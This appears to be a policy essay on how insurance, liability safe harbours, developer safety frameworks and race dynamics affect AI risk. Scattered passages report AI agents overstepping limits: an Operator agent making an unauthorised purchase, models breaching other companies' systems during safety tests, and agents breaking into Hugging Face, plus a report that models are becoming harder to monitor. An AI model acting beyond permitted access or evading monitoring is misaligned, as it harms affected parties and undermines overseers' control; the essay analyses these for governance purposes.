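Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurance did little to reduce customers' exposure to attacks. The Institute for Law & AI published their article without endorsing it. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers lacked the data to tell which defences worked. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and feared that closer inspection would drive customers to competitors. Most therefore based premiums on a company's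 revenue or industry, so insured companies had little financial reason to spend more on security.

Insurers could also reduce claims without reducing attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff describe insurer-supplied lawyers who kept details of a company's defences out of investigation records in case those details helped someone suing the company. This protected the company in court but made it harder to learn from the attack.

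Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit. It links their worries about cyber risk to the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of using yearly questionnaires.

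The two accounts are compatible if insurers can enforce simple, checkable safeguards but cannot reward good security in general. The same safeguards may not help much with AI. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92 per cent of AI incidents. The article is based on an interview with Erin Kenneally, who has a commercial interest in the conclusion because her company plans to sell insurers evidence about AI risk.

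Trout responds to the pricing problem by arguing that even a crude premium rises as a company grows, which discourages the company from deploying risky technology too widely. In Shavell's terms, such a premium restrains activity but does not reward care. The premium helps only if companies would otherwise ignore the losses, as Trout thinks AI developers tend to. A cautious firm that had held back for fear of lawsuits may deploy more once it is insured.

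### A narrow requirement or a broad one

Trout doubts that insurers will restrain the leading AI developers unless governments intervene, and compares two ways of making insurance compulsory.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What the policy covers | Many harms, most of them small | Named catastrophes |
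| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Usual exclusions, such as failures of critical infrastructure | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including one the developer owns | Independent insurers with strong finances |

Under the broad version, Trout expects insurers to compete for business and wait to see what claims arrive. The largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, known as captives, which are not independent of the companies they are meant to check. Under the narrow version, an insurer that would owe $2 billion after a catastrophe would have to model the danger and demand safeguards in advance.

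Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell $2 billion of cover. Trout expects that they would not offer limits well above $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten them with a compulsory insurance pool if they did not. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year.

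Trout accepts that companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay a $20 billion claim themselves, so the case for the narrow version rests mainly on outside scrutiny. A mutual might not provide enough of it. No single company would control the mutual, and its members would have technical knowledge that insurers lack, but its members might also share an optimism about their products. The nuclear industry's mutual is an encouraging precedent, though reactor operators, unlike AI companies, were not racing to build more powerful systems every few months.

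### Cover for AI at the end of 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they did not exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that lawyers call this "silent AI". If an insurer did not consider AI when setting the premium, a company can give an agent more work without paying more for cover. This resembles the free insurance that does the most damage in the earlier model, where the insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, which CSIS cites, estimated that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent policies whose premiums did not account for it.

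Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording for most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

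An insurer with permission to exclude AI may not use it. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to exclude AI. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as still preparing to exclude AI. The same month, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. In September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found the market split, with no clear standard.

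Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. Munich Re, a large German company, agrees a target accuracy with the customer and pays if the AI system falls below it. AIUC sells up to $50 million of cover, but only for agents that meet its safety standard, which outside evaluators check every quarter. Armilla offers up to $25 million. These insurers inspect what they cover, as Trout recommends, but their coverage limits are far too small for the leading developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle one copyright case.

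Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries about AI cover are exaggerated. They point out that insurance policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyber insurance. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### Whether companies notice that cover has gone

Withdrawing insurance can quickly stop an activity when a third party requires proof of cover. Trout writes that large construction projects and commercial aviation stopped after the 2001 attacks because bank loans often required terrorism insurance. In 2012, Western governments cut Iran's oil exports partly by denying tankers the liability insurance that most major oil ports required for docking.

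Few businesses face a comparable check when they adopt AI, and many seem not to know that their insurance cover has changed. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns insurance brokers that most of their clients have not looked into whether they are covered. Kenneally also believes that many companies have lost cover without realising it. Insurers and their suppliers gain from such warnings, but the law was uncertain enough that a company could misread its position. Companies may also overlook the change because few claims involve businesses like theirs. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appeared.

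An unnoticed exclusion removes the insurance without reducing the moral hazard. In the earlier model, a firm that believes its insurer will pay 75 per cent of a loss accepts a 20 per cent risk of losing 20. If an exclusion has removed that cover, the firm's expected loss is 4, compared with 1 if it had known and taken more care. Victims are also worse off if the firm cannot compensate them without its insurer.

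CSIS predicts that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but nobody appears to have measured this. The leading developers have kept releasing more powerful models despite their lack of cover, although they might have moved even faster with it. Researchers could learn more from ordinary businesses, because policies come up for renewal at different times and states differ in which exclusions they have approved. If exclusions restrain adoption, companies that renewed early in states that approved them should have expanded their use of AI more slowly than similar companies that still had silent cover, under policies that don't mention AI. Researchers could also ask the companies whether they knew about the exclusions.

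### The nuclear precedent

American utilities largely refused to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell them enough. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to buy insurance, directed claims to them and capped total liability. The government backed the private insurance. Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers.

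The Act is a clear example of a licence effect, since it removed an obstacle that had kept companies out of a dangerous industry. The country then built roughly a hundred commercial reactors, although the government also encouraged nuclear power in other ways. Whether the Act increased total harm depends partly on what would have generated the electricity instead, since coal, for example, also kills people through air pollution.

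In the version CSIS describes, each operator has its own insurance, and after a very large accident all the operators contribute to a second layer of compensation. Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage, the responsible operator's insurer pays $500 million, and all 100 operators share the rest equally. The responsible operator then pays $95 million, less than 1 per cent of the damage, so it has much less reason to be careful than if it owed the full amount. But the other 99 operators also pay $95 million each, which gives them a reason to watch it.

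Trout reports that serious incidents at American reactors have since become less than a tenth as common, while each plant has produced more energy, and credits insurers with much of the improvement. American Nuclear Insurers inspects each site and charges more for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal nuclear regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index.

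That agreement suggests the insurers can recognise a dangerous plant, but it isn't evidence that their surcharges made plants safer. The regulator and the industry's safety institute were also pressing operators to improve, so it is hard to tell how much the insurers contributed.

The evidence that insurers estimated the danger well is stronger. A 1981 analysis of their premiums implied that they expected one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government study had estimated one per 20,000. With 100 reactors, that would mean an accident every four years rather than every 200. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

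CSIS doubts that the Act could be copied directly for AI. A reactor accident happens at one known site, while a fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. CSIS still favours the Act's layered structure, because companies would have to pay substantial sums before taxpayers did. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private insurance, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

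### Immunity in return for safety measures

The nuclear industry got a limit on its liability in return for buying insurance. Several recent proposals would instead protect AI developers from liability if they publish safety information or pass an audit. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this conditional immunity, a form of safe harbour, "the carrot", as opposed to the stick of ordinary liability. The table shows the main American measures, based on Haykel's report and CSIS's account from August 2026.

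| Measure | What the developer must do | Protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Pass an audit by a private body that the state has approved | A defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage | Before the legislature in August 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Publish details of the system's training data, limits and known failures | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals, such as doctors, use the system | Introduced in 2025; lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first |
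| Ohio HB 628 | Have a state-licensed body verify the system | Courts presume that the developer is not liable for the risks verified | In committee in August 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Have a state-licensed body verify the system | Verification counts as evidence in civil lawsuits | Signed in June 2026; pilot starts in July 2027 |

Connecticut's measure is the only one of these that has become law, and it offers the weakest protection. Under Ohio's proposal, an injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as hiding a danger from the verifier. New York and Illinois require audits of leading developers but offer no immunity in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broader federal discussion draft in June 2026, which CSIS sees as bringing independent verification to Congress. CSIS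 supports the idea, but its research was sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed it.

Haykel raises several objections. Private auditors need customers, so they may compete by being lenient. A state official may not know enough to recognise a bad auditor, and an audit can go out of date within months as AI improves. Developers with the most dangerous systems may also stay out of a voluntary scheme.

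The science of auditing AI may not be good enough to justify immunity either. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before making a purchase, but in February 2025 the agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission. A competent auditor could have confirmed that the safeguard existed and still missed that it could fail.

Immunity can also undermine regulation by insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), a response to a draft report on AI policy in California, argues that insurance probably will not work without liability. If nobody can sue a certified developer, its insurer expects no claims and has no reason to inspect it.

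### When immunity is worth more than the safety measures cost

Suppose an AI system causes $20 million of expected harm a year, but victims recover only half of it because the cause is often hard to prove. The developer therefore expects to pay $10 million a year in damages. It also spends $1 million a year on monitoring, without which the expected harm would be $6 million higher and the damages $3 million higher.

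Suppose a certificate requires extra safety measures that cost $3 million and prevent $4 million of harm. Society would gain from them, but they would save the developer only $2 million in damages, so it does not take them voluntarily. If the law offers immunity to certified developers, the developer will pay the $3 million to escape $10 million of liability. But the certificate does not require monitoring, and the developer stops monitoring because it no longer reduces the damages it has to pay.

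Expected harm then rises to $22 million a year, because the certified measures prevent $4 million but the missing monitoring would have prevented $6 million. The table compares this, in millions of dollars a year, with rules that only reduce the damages a certified developer owes.

| Share of normal damages still owed | Certified? | Monitors? | Developer's total cost | Expected harm | Harm plus safety spending |
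|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no safe harbour) | No | Yes | 11.00 | 20 | 21 |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | 8.00 | 16 | 20 |
| 25% | Yes | No | 5.75 | 22 | 25 |
| None (full immunity) | Yes | No | 3.00 | 22 | 25 |

The developer keeps monitoring only if it still owes more than a third of normal damages, and it seeks the certificate only if it owes less than seven eighths. The safe harbour reduces harm when the developer's share of damages falls between those limits. Full immunity is worth far more to the developer than the measures cost, but it makes the public less safe.

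A good safe harbour can still increase adoption. At 50 per cent, the developer's costs fall by $3 million, so it may lower its price and sell more. If harm per use stays the same as sales grow, sales could rise by 25 per cent before total harm returned to $20 million. Growth beyond that would increase harm overall unless the extra uses replaced something more dangerous.

Haykel suggests several kinds of limited protection, including a cap on damages. A cap would still partly deter small accidents, but the developer would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the cap. Another option is immunity only from claims by the businesses and users that chose the system. Bystanders could still sue, so the developer would still have a reason to protect people who never agreed to the risk.

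A developer whose system does twice as much harm has twice as much liability to escape, so the most dangerous developers gain the most from immunity if the audit is easy to pass. Haykel's worry that they will stay out applies if the audit is strict enough to expose them. Connecticut's pilot may show which happens, because the University of Connecticut will evaluate it and recommend whether to make it permanent. To find out, the university would need to record the accidents and safety spending of developers that did not apply as well as of those that did.

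## Safety commitments by AI developers

The leading AI developers have written safety conditions for themselves, known as frontier safety frameworks, while lawmakers are still debating whether to reward developers for meeting such conditions. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, though the developers still choose what it contains.

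### How a framework works

A framework consists of if-then rules. The developer names a danger, such as biological weapons, and defines a level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. The developer tests each new model against this threshold. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before proceeding.

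One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for such models include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous requests. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, so it released the model with these safeguards in place.

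OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those it rates "Critical". Rules that apply only to release do not prevent accidents in the laboratory. Nolan (2026) reported in an August Fortune newsletter that Meta had become the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing.

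A rule that forbids release until safeguards are ready also implies that the developer may release the model once they are. The rule delays release if the developer would otherwise have released the model at once, but it produces a licence effect if the developer would have held the model back, perhaps for fear of lawsuits, new regulation or a staff revolt.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, for use in securing their software. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

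On the favourable reading, Anthropic gave up about two months of sales so that defenders could repair their systems first, and the public never had access without safeguards. The danger seems to have been real. In June, the research group Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

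On the unfavourable reading, Anthropic described a class of model as too dangerous for general use and about two months later was selling one, with safeguards that made the sale defensible. If Anthropic would otherwise have kept the model restricted, the safeguards increased the use of a dangerous technology.

The break-even rule from tobacco shows that the benefit of safeguards depends heavily on what a guarded public release is compared with. If the safeguards stop 95 per cent of harmful uses, they prevent nearly all the harm that an unguarded public release would cause. But a guarded public release causes less harm than restricted access only if harmful attempts rise less than twentyfold. Opening a model to everyone could easily raise them by more than that, because Anthropic had picked the first users itself. This calculation counts only misuse, though, and wider release also helps people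 who look for flaws in order to fix them.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have done if the safeguards had not worked. The sequence shows that a developer will delay a valuable product for safety reasons, but not whether the delay or the eventual permission had the larger effect.

### How the frameworks have changed

Since 2025 developers have extended their frameworks to more dangers while weakening some of their promises to stop.

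OpenAI's April 2025 revision dropped persuasion from the dangers the company tracks. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that the looser requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

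Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some internal uses of powerful models.

The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, drops Anthropic's original promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, even if its rivals did not stop. In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

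More reporting makes a developer's actions easier to see, but a weaker promise to stop means the framework restrains the developer less. OpenAI's clause about rivals also makes its safeguards depend on the behaviour of its least careful competitor. Both companies were responding to a real problem, because a developer that stops alone loses business and may not make the world much safer.

### How competition can use up a safety gain

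Economists and political scientists have modelled this problem as a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes two states competing for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Each can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn. A disaster caused by either state harms both.

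The following case applies their rules to two equally advanced rivals, using the values from their example of mild hostility. An attempt with the weaker version has a 45 per cent chance of winning the race, a 50 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The powerful version has a 5 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and a probability d of causing a disaster, and otherwise it wins. After each round without a result, each state has a 25 per cent chance of mastering the technology, and can then win safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by 0.3.

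If both states use the weaker version, the race ends in disaster 8.7 per cent of the time. Each state has an even chance of winning if there is no disaster, so its expected loss is:

0.087 + 0.913 × 0.15 = 0.224

If one state switches to the powerful version and its rival does not, the state that switches gets the first attempt and almost always ends the race. Its expected loss is about d + 0.014. If d is below about 0.21, it therefore gains by switching, and its rival then switches too.

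| Chance of disaster per attempt with the powerful version | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Weaker | 8.7% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21.0% |
| 15% | Powerful | 15.8% |
| 10% | Powerful | 10.5% |
| 6% | Powerful | 6.3% |

Making the powerful version slightly safer, from 25 to 20 per cent risk per attempt, more than doubles the overall risk, because both states now use it. Further safety improvements reduce the overall risk, but it stays above its starting level until the risk per attempt falls to about 8 per cent. This assumes that the rivals settle on the safest pair of choices that neither would gain by changing alone. If both already use the powerful version at 25 per cent, every improvement lowers the overall risk.

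The result also depends on how much the rivals fear losing. If the penalty for losing is 0.6 instead of 0.3, both states use the powerful version even at 25 per cent. The same improvement then reduces the chance of disaster from 26 to 21 per cent. Greater hostility makes the race more dangerous, but safety work is then more likely to reduce the danger, because the rivals are already less cautious and have less caution to give up when safety improves.

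A rival's position in the race also affects how much risk it takes. Stafford and colleagues find that a bitter rival that is behind but still has a chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can compete equally well with less risk. A rival too far behind to win may give up, which is safer still. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which had people play a two-player race, reports the same danger in its title.

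Stafford and colleagues warn against overgeneralizing their results and do not claim that safety research always does harm. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a partial advance until it makes powerful systems much safer. The players in their model are states that seek military or political advantage and consider a shared disaster worse than defeat. A company's managers may weigh disaster against bankruptcy differently.

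### When safety work still helps

Trager, Bova and colleagues' *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (2022) lets users explore a related model of competing companies. A company can use a safety breakthrough to build the same product with less risk, or a more capable product with the same risk. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains that competition can push companies towards the more capable product until the entire safety gain is lost.

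As in the capped version of Trammell's model, this stops once companies reach a "performance boundary", where building anything more capable would cost too much. From then on, every safety improvement reduces risk.

Total risk can also rise in the model, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The rise requires the breakthrough to make systems of every capability safer, and it depends on a particular formula for who wins the competition. Risk rises more easily in Stafford and colleagues' model because its states choose between a few distinct versions, so a small change can move both states from one version to the next. Real developers can adjust a model's abilities and safeguards more gradually, although the decision to release a new class of model may be closer to a jump.

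Spending more on safety may not be enough if spending on capability grows at the same rate. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, divide a developer's computing power between capability and safety. With constants omitted, the odds of avoiding a disaster are:

Odds = (safety computing)^α / (capability)^θ

α is how quickly safety work reduces risk, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as the system grows more capable. Suppose that α is 0.5, θ is 2, and capability grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it. If a developer doubles its computing and safety budgets, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 0.71. A 10 per cent chance of disaster would rise to nearly 14 per cent, even though the developer still spends the same share on safety. To keep the risk at 10 per cent while doubling its computing budget, it would have to quadruple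 its safety budget. If θ were 0.5, doubling both budgets would make the system safer. Whether a pledge to devote a fixed share of resources to safety prevents risk from rising therefore depends on θ, which the developer does not control.

### An estimate for today's developers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies a race model to the largest AI companies. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan assumes that three developers put half their computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety, and that this carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. He takes the risk figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents it as an illustration.

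If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if developers did not respond by racing harder. Their response cancels about a quarter of the potential reduction, or roughly −0.26 on Evans's scale, where −1 means that changes in behaviour have cancelled the whole benefit. With larger improvements, it cancels up to about a third.

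Gan also calculates what happens if every developer puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety. Capability research rises to 75 per cent, which leaves no computing power for paying customers, and the risk falls to 54 per cent. A common rule that also limited speed would bring the risk down to 4 per cent. Gan's model leaves out income from customers, so it probably exaggerates how far real companies would speed up.

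One developer acting alone can still reduce the risk. If it almost stops capability research, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound every developer.

The three models' predictions therefore range from a modest loss of the safety gain to a complete reversal. A partial loss seems the best guess, because a reversal requires both developers who are holding back and a safety advance just large enough to tempt them to proceed. But none of the models uses data on how developers have responded to past safety work.

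### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to Gan, the accord has four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

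The accord is voluntary and at first had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold its first board review. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

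A company could therefore meet every December deadline without changing a model or delaying a release. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speed. The accord's audits could reduce risk by improving safety work, but Gan's model does not measure how much they would improve it, and the companies need not publish the audit results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

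The accord could still restrain developers indirectly. An auditor who finds a serious fault gives the board a reason to act, and directors would find it hard to explain in court why they ignored a written warning. But the accord could also become a licence for riskier automation if politicians or customers treat hiring an auditor as proof of safety. That danger would grow if lawmakers offered conditional immunity in return for the audits.

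An earlier federal arrangement for reviewing models is harder to judge because the government has kept its details private. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), an executive order of 2 June asked developers for access to advanced models a month before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates urged the president in September to publish the rules for these reviews. Nolan reported that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start.

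### Amodei's proposals

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to go further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules to pace development.

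*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes proposed rules that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, so the rules would cover accidents like those in the summer's safety tests. The government could block any release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones.

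Anthropic has begun to follow some of these proposals on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and it has postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks. A company without safety concerns would not choose these delays, so they are better evidence of restraint than a general promise.

These commitments would probably have less effect than the headline figures suggest. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. But postponing the training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or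 three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low, and all the estimates are midpoints of wide ranges.

Anthropic gets credit for far more delay than it has caused if regulators or the public treat the postponed training run as a six-week pause. Public commitments like this one are also the most likely to cause moral licensing, but nothing suggests that Anthropic has relaxed other safeguards in exchange.

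### Limits and certificates

Some of these assurances can stop a developer, while others only record that somebody has checked.

| Assurance | Can it stop or delay a model? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own framework | Yes, until the named safeguards are ready | The developer, which can also rewrite the framework |
| The June executive order | Perhaps by up to a month, if the developer takes part | The developer, after giving the government access |
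| The White House accord | No | The developer and its board |
| Amodei's risk assessments, tests and inside evaluators | Not by themselves | Evaluators report what they find |
| Amodei's power to block training or release | Yes | The government |
| Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days | It delays using a model to build the next one, but not selling it | The law, with an agency able to lengthen the wait |
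| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The same, for a shorter time | Anthropic |

Certificates can still matter, because a government needs reliable evidence before it blocks a model. That evidence may be getting harder to collect. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become harder to monitor.

Amodei favours blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This would turn the if-then rule of a company's framework into law, but it would also work partly as a permission, because a developer could proceed once it had satisfied the government. The rule would reward safety research, though judging by the race models, developers would use some of the gain to build more powerful systems. Lifland prefers a limit on the computing power that companies may use for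 AI research, which would not loosen as safeguards improved. Such a limit is closer to Gan's common rule, but it would also slow developers whose safeguards were already good enough.

None of these measures makes a developer pay for harm, but California is trying to. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case is a good test of liability because it lacks two common obstacles. Everyone knows whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI has the money to pay damages. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to spend money on containment before they release anything. The court might treat a company's published safety policy as evidence of care, or as a list of precautions the company knew about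 and failed to take.

### What developers and critics argue

Amodei's main argument for safety commitments is that they spread between companies, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a careful company publishes a safety method, others can adopt it. When his company hires people who admire one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and he says those companies then become much more interested. He believes this works best when the careful company is in the lead, and admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

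The race models partly support him. In Gan's model, rivals slow down somewhat when one developer does. Jensen and colleagues find that a developer with a large enough cost advantage can both win and be safe. They also find that helping a developer who is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but helping one who is only somewhat more worried often increases it. Whether Anthropic's commercial success makes AI safer may therefore depend on how much more careful it is than its competitors, which nobody has measured.

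Safety commitments may also cost developers less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced the waiting period and the postponed training run, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. One morning's trading is weak evidence. But if investors and customers reward restraint, competition could strengthen commitments instead of eroding them.

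Critics doubt that building AI carefully is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

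Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay cures and other benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Conditional permission allows useful systems at little risk if a few more months are enough to solve the problem. But if solving it takes years, a framework that a company can satisfy in two months probably tests for the wrong thing.

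### What would count as evidence

The public record contains delays, revised thresholds and restricted models, but each can be a sign of either restraint or a licence for riskier automation. The information needed to tell which is mostly held inside the companies.

| What happens | More likely a brake if | More likely a licence if |
|---|---|---|
| A developer delays a release | It misses a date it had set before testing, and adds safeguards in the meantime | The model was not ready anyway |
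| A developer moves a threshold | It does so before any model comes close, and explains why with new evidence | It loosens the threshold just as a model reaches it |
| A developer withholds a model | It keeps the model back while rivals sell similar ones | It releases similar models as soon as it can cite safeguards |
| A model passes an audit | The developer keeps the same limits on its use | The developer quickly gives it more users or more freedom than planned |

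Recording planned release dates in advance would help most in showing whether a developer's safety framework acts as a brake on releases or a licence for riskier ones. Before testing a model, the developer could give an outside auditor its planned release date and say what it would do if the safeguards failed. The auditor could later compare the plan with what happened. The framework would have acted as a brake if the developer had planned to release the model anyway, and as a licence if it had planned to keep the model restricted but released it because the safeguards passed.

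Researchers could also make a rough comparison between signatories and large companies that have not signed the accord, such as Microsoft and Amazon. If signatories start releasing models sooner after testing, or giving agents more freedom, and the others do not, the accord may be acting as a licence. Because the companies chose whether to sign, researchers would need to compare each one with its own earlier behaviour, starting with releases from before September 2026.
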